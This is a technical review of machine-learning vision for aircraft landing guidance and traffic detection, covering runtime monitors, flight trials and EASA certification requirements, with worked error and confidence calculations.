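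More points on the runway also help. From 1 kilometre away, the limit along the approach fell from over 400 metres with four points to less than 26 metres with 30. The simulated errors were independent, but glare along one edge of a real runway could shift many points in the same direction.

With four corners and six unknowns, the method can handle a fault in only one corner at a time. Bruvik and colleagues assume that each corner fails independently in one picture out of 10,000, which makes double faults rare enough to ignore. They chose this rate without data, since nobody has measured how often networks make such errors. Independence is also doubtful, because a misplaced runway end always moves two corners, and so does snow that hides the end of the runway. At the assumed rate, about four pictures in 10,000 have a faulty corner. If one in 40 of these had two faulty corners, double faults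 alone would use up the simulation's entire risk budget of 10⁻⁵.

### Looking inside the network

A monitor can also examine the network's internal values. Valentin and colleagues did this in a 2026 interpretability study, using a vision transformer trained to find runway corners in LARD 2.0 images. The transformer divides each crop into a grid of 16 by 16 squares and represents each square with 384 numbers. A final layer with only about 1,500 parameters turns these numbers into corner positions, so they must already contain nearly everything the network needs for the task.

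The 384 numbers have no obvious individual meaning, so the researchers broke each description z into a few recurring patterns, which they call atoms:

z ≈ x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + … + x₅₁₂d₅₁₂.

Each d is an atom and each x is its strength. At most eight of the 512 strengths may be nonzero for any square. The K-SVD algorithm found the atoms from about 237,000 descriptions, and these atoms reproduced more than 90 per cent of the variation.

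Next, the researchers separated content (the runway's shape and markings) from style (colours, haze and the look of a particular simulator). They used four of the dataset's image sources, all of which show runways from an approaching aircraft. For each atom, they measured how often it was active in each source and divided the standard deviation of the four rates by their average. An atom active in 5, 5, 6 and 4 per cent of squares scores about 0.14, while one active in 18, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 per cent scores about 1.5. They labelled the lower-scoring half of the atoms as content and the other half as style.

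The squares that activated selected content atoms most strongly contained threshold markings, runway edges and the horizon. The style atoms responded to textures and rendering faults. The researchers then estimated how much the final layer relied on each atom by multiplying the layer's sensitivity to the atom by the atom's average activity. Content atoms accounted for 82 per cent of the total.

This percentage did not distinguish a good network from a worse one. A version not first trained on ordinary photographs had a median error of 3.2 pixels instead of 1.9, but still relied on content atoms for 80 per cent. The labels also depend on the four sources, so if all four show clear skies, an atom that responds to clear sky will count as content. The researchers did not remove atoms to see whether the predictions changed, which would have been a more direct test of what the network uses.

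They also built a monitor that checks whether enough of the expected atoms are present. It calculates

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−b − Σ βⱼaⱼ)),

where aⱼ is 1 if atom j is active and 0 otherwise. The weights βⱼ cannot be negative and b cannot be positive, so the monitor leans towards rejection unless it finds atoms that count in favour of the picture. The researchers call a rejected picture "out of model scope". In one setting, the monitor used only 34 of the 512 atoms, 78 per cent of them content atoms.

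The test compared crops that contained the runway with crops from the same pictures in which all four corners were out of view. The monitor had an AUROC of 0.96, which means that in a random pair with one crop of each type, it gives the runway crop the higher score 96 per cent of the time. This may be less useful in flight than it sounds, because if both groups' scores followed bell curves of equal width, a limit that wrongly rejected 1 per cent of the runway crops would catch only about 56 per cent of the crops with no corners in view.

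The test also covers a failure that is easy to detect, since the runway corners are missing altogether. A more dangerous picture might show the runway clearly while the network puts its corners in the wrong place. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) call any input that the model gets wrong "out of model scope". By that definition, a picture can contain all the right atoms and still be out of scope.

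Valentin and colleagues present their method as evidence for one part of EASA's 2024 guidance. By their reading, EASA wants developers to monitor a network's input, output and internal representation of the situation, and the third lacked a practical method. They reasonably describe the content-style test as a minimum condition, not as proof that the network is correct. A reviewer could look at the atoms and question a network that relied mainly on simulator textures, but could not infer from the 82 per cent figure how often the network would misplace a runway.

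### Three monitors measured on the same pictures

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) report the error and rejection rates that the two landing studies lack. They trained a small YOLOv5 network to draw a box around the runway and tested it on 2,212 synthetic LARD pictures of 79 new runways. The network made a mistake in 20.2 per cent of the pictures under a strict rule requiring an overlap of at least 0.7.

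They added three monitors:

- **Approach cone:** uses position and orientation from other sensors to check that the aircraft is within the geometric limits of the ODD.
- **Image statistics:** rejects pictures whose brightness, colour saturation, entropy or number of edges is extreme compared with the training pictures.
- **Internal values:** records the range of values near the network's output for correct detections in training, and rejects detections outside those ranges.

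The first two columns of results below are percentages of all the pictures. The last column follows from them.

| Monitor | Wrong and rejected | Right but rejected | Share of accepted pictures that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 20.2% |
| Approach cone | 4.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Image statistics | 4.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Internal values | 4.0% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

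Together, the monitors caught about half of the network's mistakes, but they also rejected 39 per cent of the pictures it had got right. Most of the benefit therefore came from using fewer pictures, and the ones that remained were only slightly more reliable. Some of the pictures that the network had got right were rejected because the test set includes pictures from outside the approach cone, which the cone monitor is supposed to reject even if the network is right.

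Dario and colleagues also altered the pictures. With the strongest random noise, the image-statistics monitor rejected every picture, so it caught all the network's mistakes. In the thickest fog, it caught nearly all the mistakes but also rejected many pictures in which the network had found the runway, amounting to 67 per cent of all pictures. With moderate frosted-glass blur, the network was wrong in 38.6 per cent of pictures, and the monitor caught less than a sixth of those mistakes.

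These results support the argument in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) that a good monitor should reject the network's wrong answers and accept its right ones, whether or not the input is unusual. For example, fog makes a picture unusual, but the network can often still find the runway. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many good pictures for use in safety-critical systems.

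### When the monitor fails with the estimator

The calculation for 100,000 landings assumed that the monitor catches 99 per cent of bad estimates, whatever their cause. But a monitor that uses the same picture as the estimator may be unable to recognise some types of error at all. Suppose it misses every bad estimate in a tenth of the cases and still catches 99 per cent of the others. The share of landings with an undetected bad estimate is then

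0.001 × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁴,

or about one in 9,000 instead of one in 100,000. Improving the monitor's performance on the other nine-tenths would hardly change this.

These checks can miss an error in which the network identifies the wrong runway. Suppose an airport has two parallel runways of the same size, 400 metres apart, and the network marks the corners of the left one when the crew intends to land on the right one. The geometric check passes because the four corners fit a runway of the expected shape. The internal monitor detects runway edges and threshold markings, and brightness and contrast are normal. Yet the estimated position is 400 metres to the side of the aircraft's true position.

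The experiments on internal values did not test this case. About 64 per cent of the pictures in that study come from airports with parallel runways, so the researchers painted a small coloured square in the corner of those pictures to show which runway the network should find (red for left, blue for right and green for centre). This is a sensible way to define the task, but the monitor does not check whether the network found the indicated runway.

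The geometric check can also miss an error if the software uses the dimensions of the wrong runway. A runway 45 metres wide and 3 kilometres long, seen from 3 kilometres away and 157 metres up, has the same outline in the picture as one 30 metres wide and 2 kilometres long, seen from 2 kilometres away and 105 metres up. The software can therefore calculate the wrong distance and height without producing a mismatch.

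Using dissimilar algorithms or sensors reduces shared faults, as *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out. A second network may not be enough if it uses the same camera, because glare or a dirty lens could affect both networks. A satellite receiver or radio altimeter does not depend on light. The altimeter would easily show the difference between 157 metres and 105 over flat ground, but not between two parallel runways.

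A runway database, which lists each runway's position, direction and dimensions, provides another check. It can reveal the wrong runway if that runway differs from the intended one in length or width. For identical parallel runways, it helps only when combined with an independent position. But the estimator and the geometric monitor both rely on the database's coordinates, so if an entry is 50 metres out, both will accept a position that is 50 metres out.

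An independent position check is the most direct solution to the parallel-runway problem. A satellite position accurate to 10 metres would reveal a 400-metre error. The approach-cone monitor uses this kind of information, but its cone extends 4 degrees to each side, so an aircraft lined up with one of two runways 300 metres apart is inside both cones until it is about 4.3 kilometres from the aiming point. Comparing the camera's position estimate directly with the satellite position would be a much stronger test, though it would still miss an error of a few metres, which matters just before touchdown.

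A system that combines these sensors still needs evidence about the camera. *Vertiport Navigation Requirements and Multisensor Architecture Considerations for Urban Air Mobility* (2023), which considers landing sites for air taxis, proposes using a camera for navigation only if the vision system meets its own integrity requirement. It lists finding the important types of fault as one of the main challenges. *IM-GIV* (2024) notes that few studies had addressed the integrity of satellite, inertial and camera measurements used together.

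A satellite check also weakens the case for the camera as a backup, because the check is unavailable when the satellite signals are lost. Inertial sensors, which track the aircraft's motion from a known starting point, could provide a check for a while. If their position estimate drifted by 1 kilometre an hour, it would be 100 metres out six minutes after the signals were lost. That would be accurate enough to tell apart runways 400 metres apart, but not to confirm that the aircraft was lined up with a runway's centre.

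## Flight trials of landing guidance and traffic detection

The experiments on runway boxes, corners and monitors mostly used stored or simulated pictures. In flight, the computer also has to keep up with the camera while the aircraft turns, shakes and flies towards the sun. Some flights only record pictures for training. On others, the network runs live and a display shows its estimate while a pilot flies the aircraft. On a few flights, the estimate steers the aircraft. A project can therefore report hundreds of flights even if the network affected the aircraft's path on only a few.

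### Runway guidance in Florida

The test flights for Daedalean's project with the FAA took place on 31 March 2021, at airports on Florida's Atlantic coast. Balduzzi and colleagues, who reported on them for Daedalean, used a Cessna 182 with a 12-megapixel camera under the right wing. A pilot from the avionics company Avidyne flew the aircraft. Two FAA staff on board watched the system's estimate on a tablet, but the estimate did not steer the aircraft.

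Daedalean designed the system to guide an approach from 2 nautical miles (3.7 kilometres) to 0.3 nautical miles (about 560 metres) from the runway. The operating conditions were daylight, visibility of at least 4 kilometres and a sun more than 5 degrees above the horizon.

| | First flight | Second flight |
|---|---|---|
| Take-off | 12:37 | 18:06, before sunset |
| Conditions | Clear, some scattered cloud | Glare from a low sun, then dusk |
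| Runway used in training | 4 approaches at Sebastian | 7 approaches at Sebastian |
| Runway not used in training | 4 approaches at Vero Beach | 3 approaches at Vero Beach |
| Final landing | Melbourne | Melbourne |

The researchers compared the estimates with GPS positions, which they assumed to be accurate to 10 metres. The first approach was to a runway that had supplied 25 approaches for training. The system began giving guidance at 1.9 nautical miles and stayed within a 0.3-degree corridor around the GPS track for most of the way. It measures the sideways angle from a point 2 kilometres past the start of the runway, so if the corridor extends 0.3 degrees to each side, its edge at the end of the guided part is

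(560 + 2,000) × tan 0.3° ≈ 13 metres

from the GPS track. The runway is 23 metres wide, so an aircraft that followed an estimate with this error could be just outside its edge. A pilot who can see the runway would easily correct that. The real error may have been much smaller, but a reference accurate to 10 metres cannot show it.

The FAA staff also judged by eye whether the lines on the tablet matched the runway, but this check can miss errors in the calculated position. With the 4,096-pixel camera from the earlier examples, a one-pixel error in the width of a 23-metre runway 3 kilometres away changes the estimated distance by about 110 metres, and nobody would notice one pixel on a tablet. Balduzzi and colleagues are therefore too optimistic when they argue that if the lines look right, the calculated position must be right too, provided the runway database is correct.

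The system lost track of the runway for a few seconds when the pilot deliberately made sharp turns. On the prototype computer, the network that finds the runway could run only once every 1.4 seconds, and between runs, software estimated where the runway had moved in the picture. Balduzzi and colleagues expect faster hardware to make such losses very unlikely. A test on stored pictures might have missed this problem, because the computer can take as long as it needs to process each one.

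Vero Beach, the only airport in the trial that was not in the network's training data, has parallel runways. On two approaches there, the system detected several runways at once, and its uncertainty was so high that it gave no guidance. Between airports, the system briefly tracked a river with two bridges that looked like the ends of a runway.

More serious failures appear only in the report's appendix captions. On one approach of the second flight, the system tracked an area outside the runway and displayed wrong guidance, and a similar failure occurred on another approach. The component that detects unusual inputs was unfinished and switched off that day. Balduzzi and colleagues say that the current version easily recognises this situation and gives no guidance, but that version did not fly in the trial.

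It is also unclear which runways these failures involved. The main text describes 9 approaches on the first flight and 11 on the second, including the final landings, but the appendix shows 11 and 9. This matters because a failure on an unseen runway would suggest a gap in the training data, while one at dusk would suggest a problem with light.

Two failures in 20 approaches is a rate of 10 per cent, with a 95 per cent upper confidence limit of about 28 per cent. Several approaches were deliberate stress tests and some took place in poor light, so these figures do not predict performance in normal use. Even with no failures, 20 approaches would have been too few, since the upper limit would still have been 14 per cent.

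The evening approaches tested the edge of the operating domain. On the first of the seven at Sebastian, the system engaged at 1.4 nautical miles. This distance fell as the light faded but stayed above 1 nautical mile. On the final landing at Melbourne, the system found no runway. The FAA pilots said they could see the runway in the evening when the system could not detect it. The camera had a fixed aperture and a maximum exposure of 5 milliseconds, so its images were darker than what the pilots saw. The final landing was well outside the stated conditions, and giving no guidance is safer than marking the wrong place.

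On one approach in the trial, the estimated distance and height were both slightly too low because the runway database gave the wrong width. A wrong width changes both estimates by the same proportion, so the approach angle still looks right, as in the earlier example of two runways with the same outline in the picture.

### Airbus's automatic landings

In Airbus's Autonomous Taxi, Take-Off and Landing project (ATTOL), launched in June 2018, the estimate did steer the aircraft. Airbus's *ATTOL Project Completion* (2020) reports more than 500 test flights, of which about 450 recorded video for developing the algorithms. Six flights, each with five take-offs and landings, tested automatic operation. AIN's *Airbus Demonstrates Autonomous Flight with ATTOL Project* (2020) identifies the aircraft as an A350-1000, a large airliner.

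Airbus (2020) reports that in the first automatic take-off, image recognition on the aircraft replaced the radio beams of an instrument landing system. The pilots set the throttles, then monitored the aircraft as it followed the centreline and raised its nose at a speed they had entered beforehand. *How Wayfinder is Using Neural Networks for Vision-Based Autonomous Landing* explains that Acubed, an Airbus division in Silicon Valley, set out to train a deep network to find the runway for landing because it considered handwritten rules too brittle.

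ATTOL is good evidence that a camera system can guide a large airliner through a landing. But the flight totals and the claim of success are Airbus's own, and the announcement does not include errors in metres, the weather conditions, how often the pilots intervened or how much the other sensors contributed. Even if all 30 landings succeeded and were independent, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the failure rate would be nearly 10 per cent.

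### Recording pictures at 100 airports

Recording flights determine which conditions a system's training data can cover, but they provide no direct evidence that the system works. In the undated talk *Vision Based Landing System*, Smith describes a recording campaign he led as Acubed's director of flight tests. His team used a Baron, a small twin-engine aeroplane. An early version had its camera behind the curved cockpit window, so the team rebuilt the nose with a flat plate for the cameras. A precise inertial unit recorded the aircraft's true position, a laser altimeter measured its height close to the ground, and light meters recorded brightness above and below.

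To test whether a sample of airports could represent all of them, the team visited 100 US airports in 81 flying days and made at least four approaches at each. It recorded 60 by day, 20 at night and 20 at dusk. Even if none of the 100 were used for training, the conformal method described earlier could at best guarantee a failure rate of no more than 4/101, or about 4 per cent, for new airports of the same kind. Smith says an airliner's system has to work worldwide, and a sample of US airports cannot support that guarantee elsewhere.

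The schedule may also have left gaps in the pictures. The team flew by day in summer and at night in the colder months, and its policy was to avoid icing except when climbing or descending through light ice, so the daylight pictures probably include few snow-covered runways. Acubed uses the real pictures to generate synthetic ones of conditions it could not record, such as runways that are patchy after rain or partly shaded by cloud. As the runway experiments showed, a developer still needs real pictures of those conditions to check the result.

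Acubed also ran its landing system live on the aircraft, with the output shown on an engineering display. Smith said the next step was a display for pilots, followed by a connection to the autopilot.

### Xwing's cargo aircraft

Xwing, a California company, converted a Cessna Caravan, a single-engine cargo aeroplane, to fly automatically. *AFWERX Autonomy Prime, Xwing partner for autonomous flight demonstration* (Clouse, 2024) reports more than 500 automatic flight hours over 250 flights since 2020. On 26 January 2024, the US Air Force asked the company to collect cargo from one California base and deliver it to another, which was not part of the planned demonstration. Clouse wrote the article for the Air Force, which was funding the work.

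The aircraft carried cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Xwing's chief executive told The Batch, in *Deep Learning Is in the Air*, that learned models detect aircraft and obstacles and send the detections to a conventional, rule-based flight control system, which changes course. The learned models therefore influence steering, although the rules limit how the aircraft can respond to a detection.

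Clouse writes that the technology lets the aircraft fly and avoid obstacles without human input. But in AIN's *Human in the Loop* (2022), a journalist on a demonstration flight that year found that controllers on the ground made all the changes to the planned route. Both accounts may be accurate, since they describe different flights, but they mean that the total of 500 hours cannot be treated as 500 hours of avoiding traffic. A useful report would also give the number of aircraft on conflicting paths, how many of them the system detected and how often it changed course by itself.

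It is also unclear from the published descriptions whether cameras, satellite positions or a combination guided the landings. Xwing's flights therefore show that a cargo aeroplane can complete long routes automatically, but provide little evidence about image networks.

### Measuring traffic detection in flight

Detection range is the distance at which a system first reports another aircraft. Dividing it by the closing speed gives the time left before the two aircraft are closest. At 3 kilometres, the two aircraft in the earlier head-on example had 25 seconds left. They would have 150 seconds if one were catching up with the other at a closing speed of 20 metres per second.

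An average detection range leaves out the aircraft the system never detected. Suppose a system detects eight aircraft at 3 kilometres and two at 500 metres, for an average of 2.5 kilometres. If it missed the two at 500 metres, its average would rise to 3 kilometres. A trial report should therefore list misses separately and show the spread of ranges as well as the average.

Detection range also has to be reported with the rate of false alarms. *Below Horizon Aircraft Detection Using Deep Learning for Vision-Based Sense and Avoid* (2019) measured the trade-off between the two for head-on encounters. The system reported an aircraft only after detecting it in a set number of successive pictures. With 16 pictures it produced 48 false alarms an hour, and with 31 it produced none. The average detection range with 31 pictures was 1,560 metres, which leaves 13 seconds at a closing speed of 120 metres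 per second. The strength of the zero result depends on the length of the recording. If the recording lasted one hour, the true rate could be as high as three false alarms an hour at 95 per cent confidence.

Canada's National Research Council (NRC Canada, 2024) flight-tested three camera and radar sensors against other aircraft. On average, the sensors first detected the other aircraft 20 to 40 seconds before the closest approach, which the council considers short if a person has to decide what to do. The average detection ranges were similar to those the manufacturers publish, but individual ranges varied widely between encounters. The results cover a mixture of sensors and do not measure what a neural network adds, but they are a useful check on manufacturers' claims because a public laboratory made the measurements.

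Daedalean's published results are much less complete. Future Transport-News' *Daedalean’s Visual Traffic Detection System in Work* (2021) reports the company's claim that its system tracks more than 95 per cent of intruding aircraft. The claim does not include the number of encounters, the false alert rate or how close the aircraft were when tracking began. An aircraft first tracked at 300 metres would count as a success, even though only 2.5 seconds might remain before a collision.

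Leonardo Helicopters later tested Daedalean's system on two of its helicopters. Warwick, in *Leonardo Flight Tests Daedalean’s AI-Based Visual Awareness System*, reports detections at up to 2.5 nautical miles, or 4.6 kilometres. At a closing speed of 120 metres per second, that leaves about 39 seconds, but this is the maximum range, so the average must be shorter. The range also depends on the size of the object. According to AOPA, the US pilots' association, Daedalean's PilotEye detector also looks for birds, gliders and parachutes. With the 4,096-pixel camera used in the earlier examples, a bird with a one-metre wingspan would cover less than one pixel at 4.6 kilometres.

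ASSURE (2021), a university alliance that does research for the FAA, found that a detection system's range and field of view had the greatest effect on keeping a safe distance from other aircraft, and that resolution had the least. If two aircraft flying at the same speed are on course to collide at a right angle, each is 45 degrees to the side of the other's direction of flight. A forward camera with a 60-degree field of view covers only 30 degrees to each side, so the other aircraft would never appear in its images, however good the system's network was.

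Leonardo's flights also tested whether the system could find the aircraft's position from images of the ground below. The system had mapped hundreds of thousands of landscape features during survey flights over two routes. The tests were a fair trial of matching pictures to a map, but two routes provide little evidence of how well the method works over featureless terrain or as the seasons change. The U.S. Army's *Aviation & Missile Center tests new visual navigational technology* describes a similar method on an experimental Black Hawk helicopter, intended for use when GPS is unavailable, but does not say whether the method uses machine learning.

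Another manufacturer, the Moog company Genesys Aerosystems, flew Daedalean's evaluation kit on an OH-58 Kiowa helicopter. The company's announcement, *Moog Flight Tests Daedalean’s Ailumina Visual Awareness System* (JustHelicopters, 2024), calls the flights successful but does not give the number of flights, the weather conditions or any measured error. It shows commercial interest in the kit but does not show how accurate the kit is.

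### How late pilots see other aircraft

An imperfect traffic detector can still help, because pilots often see other aircraft late or not at all. Andrews explains in *Modeling of Air-to-Air Visual Acquisition* that a pilot notices a small target only when looking almost directly at it. An aircraft on a collision course is usually large enough to see long before the pilot happens to look in the right place.

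Andrews (1991) measured this in flight with pilots who had not been told where to look. The chance per second of seeing the other aircraft was

λ = βA / r²,

where A is the visible area of the aircraft, r is its distance and β is 17,000 per second per steradian, the unit for how much of the view an object fills. An aircraft with an area of 70 square feet (6.5 square metres) at one nautical mile has a 3.2 per cent chance of being seen in any one second. For pilots who had received an alert, the rate was about eight times as high.

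These rates make it possible to estimate how early a pilot would see an aircraft. At a closing speed v, the distance t seconds before a collision is vt. Adding up the chances from t₁ to t₂ seconds before the collision gives

P = 1 − exp[−(βA / v²)(1/t₂ − 1/t₁)].

The following values are for an aircraft of 6.5 square metres, a closing speed of 120 metres per second and a search that begins 60 seconds before the collision.

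| Time left | Seen without an alert | Seen with an alert from the start |
|---|---|---|
| 40 seconds | 6% | 40% |
| 20 seconds | 23% | 87% |
| 10 seconds | 47% | 99% |
| 5 seconds | 76% | Nearly 100% |

By this estimate, a pilot without an alert would not see the other aircraft until the last 10 seconds in about half of such encounters. The sensors that NRC Canada tested detected aircraft 20 to 40 seconds before the closest approach on average, much earlier than most of these pilots would. The comparison is approximate because the two sets of tests used different aircraft and closing speeds, and an average does not show how late the sensors detected aircraft in the worst encounters.

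The pilot also needs time to act on an alert. If a detector alerts the pilot 20 seconds before the collision, the pilot has about a 95 per cent chance of seeing the other aircraft with 10 seconds left to turn. If the alert comes at 13 seconds, the chance falls to 76 per cent. These figures use the higher search rate, which comes from tests of TCAS, the transponder-based warning system on airliners. They therefore assume that a camera's alert directs the pilot's eyes as well as a TCAS alert does.

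When the detector misses an aircraft, the pilot has to spot it without an alert. Pilots may be less likely to do so if they rely on the detector and spend less time looking outside. A trial that measures only what the camera detects would not show this effect, so researchers would also have to record where pilots look and when they first see each aircraft, with the detector on and off.

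## Certification projects and the rules written for them

In December 2021, Daedalean applied for approval of PilotEye, a traffic detector it had developed with Avidyne for small aeroplanes. No public report of an approval had appeared by early October 2026.

### PilotEye and Ailumina Vista

PilotEye only advises the pilot. It shows where another aircraft is, and the pilot looks for it and decides what to do. AOPA's *Daedalean PilotEye* describes it as an addition to the traffic equipment already on board and the first Daedalean product that the FAA and EASA are reviewing at the same time.

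Daedalean also has a helicopter version, Ailumina Vista. In June 2025, the company's vice-president of engineering, Sylvain Alarie, told Sampson, the editor of an aerospace testing magazine, that Daedalean was certifying Ailumina Vista at level C on a Robinson helicopter and that this would be the first such approval. AOPA says PilotEye would be the first. The two products may share a network and much of their evidence, but it is unclear from these accounts whether the authorities were reviewing one project or two.

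The authorities check the work in four audits, called stages of involvement. The descriptions of the audits below are based on Alarie's, and the results for PilotEye come from AOPA.

| Audit | What the authorities examine | Position in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The plan for certifying the system | Passed |
| 2 | The requirements and design, and whether the team followed its plan | Passed |
| 3 | About 75 per cent of the verification of the software, hardware and network | Due to begin in summer |
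| 4 | The remaining tests and corrections | Still to come |

In the first two audits, both authorities found the plan and the design acceptable. These audits provide little evidence of how well the network detects aircraft, because most of the test results come in the third.

Alarie said that most of the certification evidence would come from simulation and tests, with some flights to confirm how pilots use the system. For training, Daedalean also pastes pictures of aircraft into real scenes to create more encounters and lighting conditions. But he accepted that the company still needs real data and must show the authorities that its training and verification data are independent.

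Target dates kept slipping. Alarie expected to finish in about six months. The company's chief executive, Bas Gouverneur, gave the same target, the end of 2025, in Scerri's (2025) *Inside Daedalean's push to certify machine learning avionics for the eVTOL era*. EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, said in CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* that a traffic detection system might receive its certificate early in 2026.

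Alarie's account suggests that the delay arose partly because the authorities had never reviewed such a product. Daedalean had to take them through many of the steps, and it helped write the guidance they would use to judge the product. This was probably unavoidable, since few other organisations had tried to build such a system. As the first applicant, Daedalean also had more influence over the standard than later applicants will have, which is a good reason to value the FAA's separate review.

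Destinus, a European maker of military drones, announced in August 2025 that it would buy Daedalean. Destinus (2026) announced on 5 January that it had completed the purchase, at a value of 180 million Swiss francs. It said civil work would continue, but the uses it listed for the technology included interceptors and cruise missiles, and Gouverneur became its chief military programme officer. Destinus also called Daedalean's technology "certified" without naming a certificate, so the announcement is not evidence that either authority had approved the detector.

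Demand for a civil product may depend on approval. Alarie said the first customer was military, and that civil companies liked the system but were waiting to see whether EASA would block it.

### The runway overrun system

A runway overrun warning system may have received approval before the camera, as Dubois expected when he wrote that the first approvals might come within 12 months. In July 2026, Donald reported that EASA had approved the system on Embraer's E2 airliner, after Brazil's ANAC certified it.

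The E2 system was approved, but it is not established that the system contains a trained neural network, or that this was the first approval of one. ANAC described neural networks in an Embraer system of this kind without naming the aircraft, though the manufacturer, the function and the order of events all fit the E2 system. However, when EASA (2026) described its AI work to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that September, it listed guidance, research and proposed rules, but no approved product. If the agency had just approved its first trained network, it would have had an obvious reason to mention it.

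Even a confirmed approval would be a weak precedent for PilotEye, whose developer has no trusted calculation to compare the network with.

### What the special condition requires

A special condition is a requirement that an authority writes for a novel feature its existing rules do not cover. EASA issued one for machine learning, numbered SC-AI-01, on 19 April 2022. EASA explains in *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022) that it had received proposals to use deep neural networks in recent certification projects.

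The special condition is three pages long, and its requirement is a single sentence. The applicant must show compliance with every applicable objective in Chapter C of EASA's 174-page concept paper, *First usable guidance for Level 1 machine learning applications*, and must plan the development accordingly. Applicants could otherwise treat the paper as advice, but the special condition makes those objectives mandatory for the projects to which EASA applies it.

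The objectives fall into four groups:

- **Trustworthiness analysis:** what the system is for, who uses it, and what safety and ethical questions it raises.
- **Learning assurance:** the work on data, training and verification that the W-shaped process organises.
- **Explainability:** what engineers, authorities and users can learn about how the system reaches its output.
- **Safety risk mitigation:** measures for the risk that remains because nobody fully understands the network.

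How many of these objectives apply depends on the system's AI level and on how critical it is.

EASA's legal reason for the condition is that two paragraphs in CS-23, its certification specifications for small aeroplanes, do not adequately cover explainability and ethics. It does not name learning assurance as a gap, although most of the technical difficulty lies there. This is probably because those paragraphs already require equipment to do its job and dangerous failures to be rare, so learning assurance is a new way of meeting an old requirement.

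*EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* (Waller), by the agency's representative in Southeast Asia, lists the risk of de-skilling among the ethics objectives. A clear example would be a pilot who gradually stops searching the sky because a traffic detector's camera does it.

The condition covers only CS-23. A Robinson helicopter comes under the specifications for small rotorcraft, and an Embraer airliner comes under CS-25, for large aeroplanes. EASA would need equivalent conditions for those, and Soudain said the agency was updating special conditions for CS-25. The 2022 text also refers to the first issue of the concept paper, which covers only Level 1.

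The UK Civil Aviation Authority has put the same text on its consultation website. The authority warns on the cover page that the links to EU law may be out of date, but the requirement is unchanged. A British applicant under this condition would therefore have to meet objectives that the EU agency wrote.

### What a camera function would submit

SC-AI-01 has no agreed means of compliance, so the applicant has to propose evidence for each objective. The examples below use a traffic detector and invented results.

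Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that objectives DM-07 and DM-08 require a developer to define requirements for the data, including completeness and correct labels, and then verify that the data meets them. For traffic detection, the developer could submit a list of required distances, backgrounds, sun angles and aircraft types, with the number of encounters recorded for each. It would also have to show that no flight supplied both training and test images.

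The labels also need checking. Suppose a second team examines 600 randomly chosen labels and finds six wrong. The estimated error rate is 1 per cent, with a 95 per cent upper limit of about 2 per cent. But two people can both overlook a distant aircraft that covers only a few pixels, so the developer would do better to place such labels using the distant aircraft's position from satellite navigation.

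This requires accurate clocks. If the other aircraft crosses the view at 60 metres per second and the two clocks differ by 0.1 seconds, the label is 6 metres out. At 3 kilometres, with the 4,096-pixel camera used earlier, that is

(6 / 3,000) / 0.000256 ≈ 8 pixels,

more than half the aircraft's 13-pixel wingspan. To keep the error below one pixel, the clocks must agree to about 0.013 seconds. A requirement of this kind is easy to write and test, and an auditor can check it without understanding the network.

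Objective LM-04 calls for quantifiable bounds on how well the model generalises to new inputs. Theoretical bounds are usually too loose for a deep image network, so the developer would probably submit results from an independent test set. If the detector missed 3 of 300 independent encounters, the 95 per cent upper limit on its miss rate would be about 2.6 per cent.

The submission should also give separate results for difficult conditions. Suppose 60 of the 300 encounters were in haze and two of the three misses occurred there. The upper limit on the miss rate in haze is then about 10 per cent, roughly four times the overall limit. The developer could record more hazy encounters, remove haze from the ODD, or show that the aircraft is safe even with a miss rate of 10 per cent. Objective LM-06 also requires evidence that converting the network for the flight computer did not make it worse,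 so the developer would repeat the test on that computer.

EASA distinguishes explanations for developers and auditors from explanations for pilots. Aviation Week's *Daedalean Advances First AI Applications With EASA Project* gives an example of the first kind. A network identified a traffic cone as a helicopter, and the explanation was that its training images showed the Robinson R66, whose rotor sits on a roughly cone-shaped pylon.

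To test that explanation, engineers could cover the pylon in pictures of the R66 and see whether the network stopped detecting the helicopter. They could then add cones and similar objects to the training data, and test the new version on objects that were not in the original or added training data. This evidence would support the explanation of one mistake, but would not show how many other objects the network mistakes for a helicopter.

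A pilot with 20 seconds to act needs much simpler information than an account of which pixels mattered. Alarie said that Ailumina Vista gives the other aircraft's position, direction and approximate size. It can also combine camera detections with radio reports, and it shows a different icon when the camera has confirmed an aircraft already reported by radio. The developer could submit simulator results showing how quickly pilots find the aircraft with this display and whether they notice when glare has made the camera unreliable.

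### From special conditions to general rules

EASA does not intend to rely on special conditions permanently. EASA used them to apply its first concept papers to certification projects while it prepared regulations. The terms of reference for that work, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, divide it into four tasks:

1. Write a general framework for trustworthy AI in aviation.
2. Write acceptable means of compliance and guidance to go with it.
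3. Adapt the rules in the areas of aviation that the EU's AI Act names.
4. Adapt the rules in other areas, such as aerodromes.

The list of rules to amend has 17 entries, from aircraft design to the licensing of air traffic controllers.

EASA published its first AI proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. According to EASA, it sets out detailed specifications in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It covers Levels 1 and 2, which AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) describes as AI-based assistance and human-AI teaming. The public comment period closed in March 2026, and Ryan found that EASA had not published its responses by September.

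The first proposal is a general framework, so it would not by itself replace the special condition for a traffic detector. A second proposal has to connect it to the rules for each area, including aircraft certification. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* gives 2026 as the planned year for the second proposal. As of September 2026, Ryan still described it as a future step.

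EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, the 2024 concept paper, has 283 pages, over 100 more than the first issue. On 3 June 2026 EASA released a proposed third issue for ten weeks of comments and called it the last concept paper planned under its current roadmap. The proposal adds advanced automation, in which a person may supervise from a distance or not be present at all. Developers can use it to plan a pilotless aircraft, but because it is only proposed guidance, it does not give them a way to certify one.

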